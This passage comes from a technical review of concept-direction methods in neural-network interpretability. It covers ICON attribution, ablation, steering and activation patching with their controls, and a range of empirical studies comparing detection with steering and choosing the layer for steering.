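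2. Remove what these combinations explain and repeat, until a new pair accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance between concepts and neurons.
3. For each pair, regress the neuron combination on the concepts one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Credit each concept with the extra variance it explains.
4. Scale these credits by the pair's share of the layer's variance and add them up over the pairs.

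The importances of all the concepts and the unexplained share $\sigma^2$ then satisfy

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1,$$

which puts every layer on the same scale.

The order in step 3 determines which concept gets credit for variance that both explain. Take two concepts with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and an output equal to the first. Separately, they explain 100 and 64 per cent of the output's variance, and ICON correctly assigns 100 per cent to the first and nothing to the second. If the output is instead the sum of the two, each explains 90 per cent by itself, but ICON gives one of them 90 and the other 10, and tiny differences in the sample determine which. The rule is meant to reduce false alarms, but it sometimes misses a concept that the model uses.

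A simulation with known answers used 90 networks trained on synthetic images. Only 15 of the 100 candidate concepts affected the images. Each method scored 30 concepts using 500 images, and its error was the share of credit it assigned incorrectly.

| Layer | ICON | Best of the alternatives at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

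ICON still misplaced a third of the credit at the earliest of these layers. Its main advantage was on irrelevant concepts that correlated with relevant ones. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance a linear probe assigned them increased 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's increased at most 1.2-fold.

The researchers then inserted a microscope-lens artefact into photographs of melanomas. A network trained without the artefact can't have learned to rely on it. On test data in which the artefact increasingly coincided with melanoma, ICON assigned it less than 1 per cent of the importance in that network's last two layers, while a linear probe assigned it up to 12 per cent. In a similar test with a timestamp, the TCAV-based score fluctuated between 0.5 and 11 per cent across test sets. For networks trained on the artefact, the importance ICON assigned to it at the output rose with the share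 of melanomas that carried it, reaching 43 per cent.

These percentages are shares of the importance assigned to the listed concepts and classes, rescaled to leave out the unexplained share, which was about 80 per cent or more at every hidden layer. A concept that has a large share in the chart may therefore account for only a small part of the layer.

The researchers applied ICON to brain scans, where they didn't know beforehand which concepts the network relied on. A network that identified binge drinkers from the scans was 60.0 per cent accurate, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the participants' sex. After the researchers retrained it on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, close to the 50 per cent for guessing.

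For a network that estimated age, a linear probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, while ICON gave it almost no importance. A statistical test of whether the prediction depended on a concept, given age and the other leading concepts, found no significant dependence on employment status. It found significant dependence on the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age, although each explained less than 1 per cent of the variance.

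ICON describes a whole dataset, so it can't explain the prediction for a single patient. At hidden layers, it also measures a concept's share of the activations, not its effect on the output. A concept that accounts for much of an early layer's activations may be absent from the last layer.

### Comparing layers, and attributions near zero

Contributions are easier to compare across layers than scores or sensitivities. If a layer's activations were ten times larger and the rest of the network adjusted to match, the concept score would be ten times larger and the derivative ten times smaller. Their product, the contribution, wouldn't change because it is in the units of the output. An evaluator can therefore plot the average contribution at each layer, using the same inputs, the same output and equivalent baselines throughout. Averages for different outputs aren't comparable, and *ConceptM³oE*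 gives a similar caution about targets on different scales.

Positive and negative attributions can cancel when averaged. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) gives the example of the attributions −1, 1, 0 and 0, which have the same average as four zeros, although their absolute values average 0.5. For image networks, the paper also plots the average absolute difference at each layer between the attribution maps of a real image and random noise, after scaling both maps to run from 0 to 1. This tests how much the attributions depend on the image, rather than on a particular concept.

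*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies a language model's ability to detect a concept vector that researchers add to its activations. For each concept, the paper sums the attribution of all the features in a layer, plus that of the part of the activations that the autoencoders can't reconstruct. For most concepts, the MLP at layer 45 has strong positive attribution. These sums divide the effect among components. Contributions read from the residual stream at several depths can't be added this way, because a concept that one layer writes and a much later layer reads would be counted at every depth in between.

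A layer can separate inputs with a concept from those without it almost perfectly, yet the concept's attribution can still be near zero. Suppose the dog scores in the city's people-counting network average 4 for photographs with dogs and 0 for those without, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If the derivative of the count along the dog direction is 0.01, a dog adds only 0.04 people to the count, because later layers barely use that direction.

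A near-zero attribution can also be an artifact of the method. The output may have levelled off, as when either of two concepts is enough to produce it, or positive and negative contributions may have cancelled. The network may also use the concept along a direction that the evaluator didn't test. Integrated gradients can reveal a contribution that gradient times input misses because the output has levelled off, and averaging absolute values can reveal cancellation. Neither helps if the evaluator hasn't found the direction that the network uses. Gradient times input, like the contributions in an attribution graph, is a local estimate that still needs testing by intervention.

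## Testing the direction by intervention

An attribution estimates how the output would respond to a change in the activations. In an intervention, the evaluator makes the change, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. This is the most direct test of whether a network uses a direction. But the output can also change for reasons unrelated to the concept, so the evaluator needs controls.

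### Ablation, steering and swapping

*Ablation* removes a direction from the activations. If $v$ has length 1, the new activation vector is

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v.$$

The photograph with activations (2, 5, 1) scored 2.0 along the "dog" direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Ablating the direction changes the activations to (0.8, 5, −0.6), which score 0. If this changes the network's output, the output depended on the direction. But 0 isn't always a neutral score. If photographs without dogs average 4, ablation may produce a score that no real photograph has, and the evaluator should set the score to 4 instead.

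An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ablated directions in ten language models that also handle images, in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. In one model, Emu3, an early and a late group of layers seem to carry copies of the same spatial information, so ablating only one group could make that information look less important than it is.

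*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

With $\lambda = 3$, the same photograph's activations become (3.8, 5, 3.4), which score 5.0. Steering shows that the output can respond to the direction, but not that the network relies on it for ordinary inputs, because the change in activations may be larger than any difference between real inputs.

*Swapping*, which researchers usually call activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. To swap only the concept score, the evaluator takes the activations $h_s$ of a source input and $h_t$ of a target input and computes

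$$h_t' = h_t + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_t)\,v.$$

A researcher can also replace a token's whole activation vector with one from another input. This tests whether that token matters at that layer, but not which part of its vector matters. The new values come from a real input, so they can't be unrealistically large, but they may combine with the target's other activations in a way that no real input produces.

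### Effects through an unused pathway

An intervention can change the output through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. Suppose coordinate 1 is 1 for photographs of dogs and 0 for all others, but the later layers use only coordinate 2, which is 0 for every real photograph. The network then doesn't use the information about dogs. The direction (0.8, 0.6) still separates the photographs perfectly, with a score of 0.8 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and adding it to an activation can change the output because it raises coordinate 2.

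Swapping the dog score into a photograph without a dog adds 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48) to its activations. The output rises from 0 to 0.48, so the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the network relies on dogs. Ablation is just as misleading because it lowers the output for a dog photograph from 0 to −0.48.

Swapping the whole activation vector exposes the mistake. The dog photograph's vector, (1, 0), gives an output of 0, the same as a photograph without a dog. A large effect from one direction is therefore suspicious if swapping the whole vector has no effect. The evaluator can also repeat the intervention with the difference of means, which changes the activations only as real dogs do. Here the difference is (1, 0), and the intervention leaves the output unchanged.

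### Random directions and the size of the push

Any large enough push changes a model's output, so the evaluator needs to compare the concept direction with a random push of the same size. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker steered three language models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. Among questions a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the share it declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. A stronger random push also changed these uncertain answers far more than confident ones. Without the random comparison, that difference might have seemed specific to the "unknown" direction.

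A random direction can be too weak a control for ablation. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of an activation vector's squared length, so removing it does almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used control directions that account for as much squared length as the tested direction.

The tested direction was the difference between a model's average text and image representations, and it was ablated on text-only inputs. In Chameleon-7B, ablating it at one layer lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 points and raised it slightly on logic puzzles. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. In a stricter test covering a block of layers, ablating the tested direction lowered accuracy by 15.2 points more on spatial tasks than on logic tasks, while the size-matched directions showed no such difference (−1.9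 points, with a spread of 3.6).

Adding the same vector to every token's activation can also affect each token differently. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out that this neither preserves an activation's length nor adjusts to the token. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 20 by 27 degrees and one of length 100 by only 6. Two steering methods can therefore differ in effective strength even when compared at the same multiplier.

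### Dose-response and damage

The evaluator should measure the effect at several doses, because the result at one dose may not hold at the next. Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of latents that ranked high for both their truth probe and the model's choice between "True" and "False". The share of answers that flipped rose to 31 per cent at 96 latents, then fell to 10 per cent when they removed all 126. The lowest-ranked latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction and cancelled part of the earlier effect. The model answered confidently throughout.

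Choosing the dose with the largest effect also favours results that are large partly by chance. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues chose their doses on 125 examples per task and confirmed the effects on another 125.

Damage to unrelated text needs its own measurement. Sadeghi and Becker ran the steered model on neutral sentences and computed

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

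where $N$ is the set of sentences, $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's predictions for the next token without and with steering, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. $K$ is 0 when steering leaves the predictions alone. They compared every direction at the same $K$, so no direction could win just by disturbing the model more. This doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task itself.

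Tiwari and colleagues counted a change of answer only if the model still replied "True" or "False". Another check is to test tasks that shouldn't depend on the concept. When Zhang and colleagues intervened on a spatial direction in a model called BAGEL, the main dose lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 53.6 points. Accuracy on external spatial benchmarks also fell, but because of the mathematics result they didn't count this as evidence of a specifically spatial effect.

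A null result is hard to interpret without a *positive control*, an intervention that the evaluator already expects to work. Without one, the null result may be due to a programming error or too small a push. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on a model's written reasoning just before it named a wrong candidate. In one model, the probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6 per cent of the time and the final answer only 22.1 per cent, close to chance. They also tried to test the final answer by steering, but the test failed its own validity check, so they drew no causal conclusion from it.

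Restoring the removed information can strengthen a positive ablation result. Zhang and colleagues ablated the direction at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, then restored it at layer 6 and recovered 8.0 of the 27.6 lost points. The same procedure around layer 20, where ablation had almost no effect, produced no similar gain.

### Evidence that separation predicts steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether concepts that separate well are also easier to steer. They used 38 datasets, of which 26 cover personas, five cover truthfulness and seven cover safety. Each item has a prompt, a desired answer and an undesired one. In six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they computed a difference of means at the last token from half of the items and used it to steer the model on the other half.

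To measure *steerability*, they subtract the logit of the undesired answer from that of the desired one and average this difference over the test items. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits this average against the steering multiplier $\lambda$. If the average rises from 0.5 at $\lambda = -1$ to 2.5 at $\lambda = 1$, the steerability is 1.

Across all combinations of model, dataset and layer, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which corresponds to about 58 per cent of the variance. In individual models the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Removing average differences between datasets, or between layers, left the overall correlation at 0.74, although the rank correlation was lower, at 0.56, when dataset differences were removed. Manifold capacity was less predictive, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.76.

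Separation may predict steering because a more accurate estimate of the direction steers the model more effectively. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's synthetic activations, the signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of other features active at once (a rank correlation of −0.33) and unrelated to how much the features' directions overlapped. However, nobody knows the true directions in real models, and Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a third factor could produce both good separation and good steering.

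In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun found a similar relationship in Llama 2-7B-Chat. He steered the model at layer 13 on 36 datasets, using 250 training pairs and 500 test prompts for each. On datasets with a higher d′ along the difference of means, steering had a larger average effect and moved the answer the wrong way on fewer inputs.

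Steering can have a good average effect and still fail on many individual inputs. It moved about a third of inputs the wrong way overall, and between 3 and 50 per cent depending on the dataset. The share was 9.5 to 22.5 per cent in the six most steerable datasets and around half in the six least steerable. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a range of 30 to 50 per cent for the same kind of vector.

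Steering also tended to work better when the training pairs gave similar directions. For each pair, Braun subtracted the negative example's activations from the positive one's, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset have equal length, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 in the first case and below 0.25 in the second. In the second case, the differences point in such varied directions that much of each one cancels in the average.

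That cancellation makes the correlation harder to interpret. The steering vector is the average difference, so a dataset whose pairs disagree gives a shorter vector and a smaller push at the same $\lambda$. The signal-to-noise ratio also rises with the squared length of this vector, so part of the link between separation and steerability may come from the size of the push. The share of inputs whose answers move the wrong way is less affected, because rescaling a small push mostly changes how far an answer moves rather than which way.

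Changing the format of the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour were as low as 0.07, but no format was consistently better. Datasets that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard to steer with the others. He concludes that one fixed vector is a poor approximation of how the model represents some behaviours.

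He also found that a linear discriminant fully separated the groups even in the poorly steerable datasets he shows. But he fitted the discriminant to 1,000 examples in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and measured the separation on the same examples, so this isn't evidence that the concept was clearly encoded.

### Decodable information that didn't help to change the output

Tiwari and colleagues changed more answers by removing latents that mattered to both their truth probe and the model's answer than by removing latents that mattered only to the probe. Removing 54 shared latents instead of 16 raised the share of flipped answers from 13 to 27 per cent. On held-out statements, the gap was small, at 12.2 per cent for shared latents against 8.5 per cent for probe-only latents.

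Ablating the whole probe direction did affect the output, though, flipping 18.1 per cent of answers. Sixteen shared latents accounted for two thirds of that effect. So the direction was both decodable and used by the model.

An experiment on a model instructed to answer deceptively shows why a change in output needs a closer look. Interfering with the model's truth direction by removing the shared latents changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Factual accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The latents influenced which word the model chose, but removing them did not make its answers more truthful.

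Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes on medical exam questions. Liu calls a mistake *overthinking* when the model answers the question correctly in at least 60 per cent of sampled attempts but reaches a wrong answer in the long attempt under study. A probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with an accuracy of 71.6 per cent, only slightly better than the 66.7 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common type. Its balanced accuracy, which weights both types equally, was 62.3 per cent.

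None of the 29 combinations of steering method, layer and strength reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. The main method changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). The probe's confidence on a question didn't predict whether steering would help with it (correlation −0.002). Steering towards refusal worked in the same setup, so a programming error is unlikely. The interventions were also strong enough to change 38 to 56 per cent of the answers in the runs Liu examined in detail. Liu puts the chance of missing a real gain of 2.5 points in all 29 tests at less than one in $10^{15}$, which seems much too confident because the tests share a model and a set of questions and so aren't independent.

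Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3, so the model was probably using something along the overthinking direction. About 88 per cent of that direction was shared with a general contrast between correct and incorrect answers, and Liu therefore suspects that steering disturbs the reasoning it is meant to repair. The direction may equally be one that correct reasoning needs. A small nonlinear network that Liu trained to alter the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the information was of some use for correction, but not through a fixed shift to the activations.

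The activations a model uses can also be in a different place from the decodable ones. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count squares and rectangles. The model counts two objects in an image with objects A and B, and one in a copy without B. When Huang and Chang copied the token for A from the first run into the second in the middle layers, the answer changed from one to two, even though A is in both images.

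The middle-layer token must have contained something about the rest of the image, but probes were poor at reading the total count from such tokens. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate on object tokens, but swapping those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes could also recover the count from the extra token that the model reads its answer from, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

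Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers the answer token gathers information from the object tokens, but that it has stopped by the last layers, so a clear count in an object token there comes too late to affect the answer. They tested 20 image pairs on one small model. When the images had more objects, the swaps often moved the answer only part of the way, which fits the finding that the middle-layer tokens carry an imprecise count.

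Zhang and colleagues tested directions in BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. A probe on the understanding pathway's direction reached 73 per cent accuracy, but ablating that direction didn't hurt spatial tasks more than logic tasks. Ablating the generation pathway's direction did hurt spatial tasks more.

They suggest three measurements to explain such cases: how much of the activations lies along the direction, how closely it matches the direction that the model uses, and which contrast the evaluator used to define it. The second requires already knowing the causal direction, so it can explain a failure but not predict one. The third matters a good deal. In Chameleon-30B, a direction taken from the model's embedding table had no effect in 19 tests, whereas one computed from real images and text produced a difference of 33.2 points between the spatial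 and logic tasks. An evaluator who had tested only the first direction would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use one.

### How far the results agree

The studies differ in what they changed and what they counted as an effect.

| Study | Change to the activations | Output measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Add the difference between desired and undesired answers | Logit gap between the two answers | Separation predicts the average effect |
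| Braun | Same, at one layer | Same | Separation predicts the average effect |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Remove latents of a truth probe | Switch between "True" and "False" | Shared latents have more effect than probe-only ones |
| Liu | Add directions that separate correct from failed reasoning | Accuracy after written-out reasoning | No reliable gain |
| Huang and Chang | Swap whole tokens between images | Predicted count | Decodable and influential layers differ |

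In the first two studies, the direction is almost certain to affect the output because the positive and negative examples differ in the answer that follows the prompt, and the researchers measure the logits of those same answers. The logit gap can also detect shifts too small to change the model's reply. By contrast, Liu's direction had to help the model reason correctly over hundreds of tokens, and accuracy improves only if the final answer changes from wrong to right.

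Weak separation explains part of Liu's result. The overthinking probe had an AUROC of 0.672, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.6 if the scores are normally distributed, so the correlation that Bhattarai and Alhanai found would predict poor steering. But a probe that distinguished overthinking from correct attempts with 81.5 per cent accuracy didn't give a reliable gain either, so weak separation can't be the whole explanation.

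The correlations also compare whole datasets or layers, while Liu's figure of −0.002 compares single questions within one dataset. Both results can be true, because a well-separated concept may respond to steering on average even if the probe's score for a particular input doesn't predict the effect of steering on that input.

The counting network is a more serious exception, because its final-layer object tokens separate the counts well but have no influence on the answer. Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Braun, steered the network in places that could still influence the answer, so their correlation doesn't extend to tokens that the rest of the network no longer uses. For a new concept, good separation along the difference of means, at a token that affects the output, makes successful steering more likely. Good accuracy from a trained probe is weaker evidence that steering will work.

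### Detection and steering favour different directions

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It measured detection by AUROC on labelled texts. For steering, another language model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method can't score well by filling replies with the concept and ignoring the question.

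| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both goals | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high on steering. Choosing autoencoder latents by AUROC greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.914, so the detection test was fairly easy and may not distinguish the better methods well. Steering scores were low partly because stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions.

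Sadeghi and Becker looked for the best direction for each goal instead of comparing finished methods. They varied the constant $\lambda$ added to the variances in the linear discriminant and compared steering effects at the same $K$. Increasing $\lambda$ gradually moves the direction from the discriminant to the difference of means. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, mainly on truthfulness and sentiment.

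Detection was best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance within the groups, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was best when $\lambda$ was between 10 and 316 times that variance, where the direction is much closer to the difference of means. In a sweep over layers, steering worked better with directions nearer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

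The distinction between filters and patterns predicts this. In the two-coordinate layer, the discriminant (1, −0.8) detects dogs better because it cancels brightness. Used as a steering vector, it darkens the representation, which the presence of a real dog doesn't do. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.78, −0.62), so it also moves coordinate 1, which responds to dogs, less than a push of the same length along (1, 0).

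How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent better than the difference of means. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for detection and steering, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

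A direction that steers badly can still be used to detect a concept. Liu's probes couldn't guide the model to better answers, but a similar probe, trained to recognise correct answers, could pick out those more likely to be right. When the model answered only the 60 per cent of test questions on which this probe was most confident, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points.

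## Choosing the layer and the encoding

A common way to choose a layer is to compute a direction at every layer and keep the layer where the direction separates the examples best. Researchers often treat that layer as the one place where the model represents the concept, but for many concepts the examples are separable over a range of layers, sometimes two ranges far apart. A layer that works well for detecting a concept can also be useless for steering.

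### Concepts form over a range of layers

Henry measured the normalised centroid distance $S(l)$ across the layers of 35 language models for seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility. He split each resulting curve at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks and called each segment a *Concept Allocation Zone*. On average, a concept had 2.2 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, the sentiment curve peaks at layer 10, while the temporal order curve peaks at layer 4 and again, higher, at layer 12, so an evaluator who kept only the best layer for temporal order would miss the peak at layer 4.

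The direction also changes between peaks. Across 34 concept-model pairs with more than one peak, the average cosine between the difference-of-means directions at a shallow peak and a deep peak was 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. These values are well above those of unrelated directions but far below 1. Henry leaves open whether these models have two encodings of the concept or one whose direction changes gradually. In either case, a direction computed at layer 4 may work badly at layer 12.

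Zone membership gives little information about a layer, because the zones cover the whole network. The number of zones also depends on the minimum peak size the method counts. In GPT-2-XL, Henry found 7 zones for the seven concepts when he required a peak to rise above the neighbouring dips by 10 per cent of the curve's maximum, and 10 zones when he required 0.5 per cent.

Henry tried to turn the curves into a rule for choosing layers, with little success. Reading the direction at the first layer after a zone gave a more precise probe than reading it at the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model. When he controlled for depth, the advantage shrank to 263 of 493, or 53 per cent, so most of the benefit came from using a deeper layer, not from the zone's boundary. The results also didn't support his prediction that ablating a direction in the middle of its zone would suppress the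 concept with the least damage. In the Pythia and GPT-2 models, the direction persists through the later layers, so ablation suppressed the concept about equally well at any of them and did the least damage near the end. In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of layer mattered more. The curves are useful for listing candidate layers, which then have to be tested.

### Directions from different layers can disagree

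*Explaining Explainability* asks when two concept vectors from different layers mean the same thing to a network. Let $f$ be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the concept vectors at those layers. The vectors are *consistent* if, for every activation vector $a$ at the earlier layer,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2.$$

In other words, adding $v_1$ at the earlier layer must always add the same $v_2$ at the later layer. The paper proves that this is possible only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period $v_1$. Ordinary networks are unlikely to have this form. For example, if $f(a) = \max(0, a)$ for a single neuron and $v_1 = 1$, adding $v_1$ raises the later value by 1 when $a = 1$ and by 0 when $a = -2$, so no single $v_2$ can match both.

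The experiments are consistent with the proof. The researchers took the "striped" vector at one layer of a ResNet-50 and optimized a vector at a later layer to reproduce its effect as closely as possible, but some error always remained. The ordinary "striped" vector at the later layer had a larger error than the optimized one, and random vectors had a larger error still, so the vectors from the two layers are related but not equivalent.

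The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion about the model. On synthetic images of coloured shapes, probes for shape concepts were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer. But for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score of the concept "cross" suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In the ResNet-50, the probe for stripes was more than 96 per cent accurate at every layer tested, but only a late layer showed that stripes made the classes "tiger" and "leopard" more likely.

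The paper recommends computing concept vectors at several layers. This reveals disagreements between layers but doesn't resolve them. Each result may be correct, because each layer has its own concept vector and a different part of the network after it.

### Reading each layer through the model's output matrix

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to choose a steering layer that requires no training. A transformer multiplies its final residual stream by an *unembedding matrix*, $W_U$, to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. For $N$ prompts, each with a correct next token $t_i$, Billa computes the share for which this early reading is right:

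$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\right].$$

Here $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the activation vector for prompt $i$ at layer $\ell$, Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the reading is correct and 0 otherwise. If the lens gives the right answer on 3 of 10 prompts, $A_{\text{lin}}$ is 0.3. Billa calls the $A_{\text{lin}}$ values across layers, plus two supplementary measures, the *Linear Accessibility Profile*.

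One test used 831 arithmetic prompts such as "2 + 5 =" and the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers Billa numbers from 0 to 25. To see how much information a more flexible decoding method could extract, Billa also trained a small neural network to adjust the activations before applying the unembedding matrix.

| Layer | Logit lens accuracy | Accuracy with the trained network |
|---|---|---|
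| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.898 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 |
| 24 | 0.643 | 0.880 |
| 25 | 0.573 | 0.850 |

For steering, Billa averaged the activations of prompts whose answer was "9" and subtracted the average for prompts with other answers. Adding this difference to the activations of the other prompts raised the probability of "9" most at layer 23, where the lens was also most accurate. A linear probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

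Billa compared several rules for choosing the layer on five kinds of prompt. Each entry in the next table is the increase in the target token's probability at the layer the rule picked. Two kinds of prompt had too few examples to test the probe's choice.

| Prompts | Best of all layers | Highest lens accuracy, final layer excluded | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
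| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, ...") | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes ("The opposite of hot is") | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Steering at the probe's chosen layer was useless for sequences but achieved 87 per cent of the best effect for arithmetic, so Billa's description of the probe's effect as near zero doesn't fit every kind of prompt. When probe accuracy is above 93 per cent at every layer, small differences decide which layer ranks first, and these may have little to do with steering. The lens chose well, but always steering at the second-to-last layer also worked well, achieving 79 to 100 per cent of the best effect. On these prompts, the lens mostly showed that steering has to happen in a late layer. This is still useful, since many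 researchers steer at the middle layer by default, and at Gemma's middle layer the effect was close to zero for all five kinds of prompt.

The rule originally failed on geography, where lens accuracy was highest at the final layer, 25, but steering there had only 0.1 per cent of its effect at layer 22. Excluding the final layer, as in the table, fixes this. Billa attributes the odd readings at the final layer to a rescaling mismatch in some models, and suspects that Gemma's final layer really is different. But under Billa's formula, the lens at the final layer should reproduce the model's answers, 60 per cent of which were correct for geography. The lens scored 28 per cent, so the measurement may be at fault. Evaluators who exclude the final layer should decide to do so before they see any steering results.

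### Three regimes, and how far they hold

Billa distinguishes three regimes. If even the trained network can't recover the answer, the layer doesn't yet represent it and no steering method can work. If the trained network succeeds but the lens fails, as at layer 18 for arithmetic, the layer represents the answer in a form that the output matrix can't decode. Steering with a difference of means then fails, though other methods might work. If the lens succeeds, steering with a difference of means works too. Billa's rule of thumb is that steering will have a negligible effect if lens accuracy stays below 0.05 at every layer, and is likely to be viable if it exceeds 0.1 at any layer.

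The trained network may make the regimes harder to tell apart, because it can compute answers that the model hasn't computed. For sequences, it recovered more than half of the answers at layer 1, perhaps by learning that "Thursday" follows "Wednesday". A control task like the one Hewitt and Liang introduced would help show how much of the success is due to the model.

To test whether the lens predicts which concepts can be steered, Billa built 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Across the 23 or 24 sets on which Billa could test steering in each model, the highest lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Some of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are about zero. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in two Qwen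 models and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.52 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B.

The answers "even" and "odd" were an exception in Gemma. Lens accuracy reached 0.265, well above the threshold, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. This is because more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above "odd" when Billa applied the output matrix to the steering vector itself.

The method also requires the model to express the concept as a particular next word. A toxic message in the input has no correct next token, and Henry points out that concepts such as credibility and refusal don't correspond neatly to single words. Billa suggests ways to extend the lens to longer answers, but the main results all concern single tokens.

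### Steering where the lens finds nothing

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested the lens with function vectors, a different kind of steering vector. A function vector is the average activation at the last token of prompts that include worked examples of a task, minus the average for prompts that don't. Nadaf computed function vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural, in six models with eight prompt templates per task. A task counted as steerable in a model if adding the vector gave an average accuracy above 0.10. It counted as decodable if, at some layer, the lens ranked the correct token in its top ten for more than 10 per cent of the unsteered prompts.

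| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

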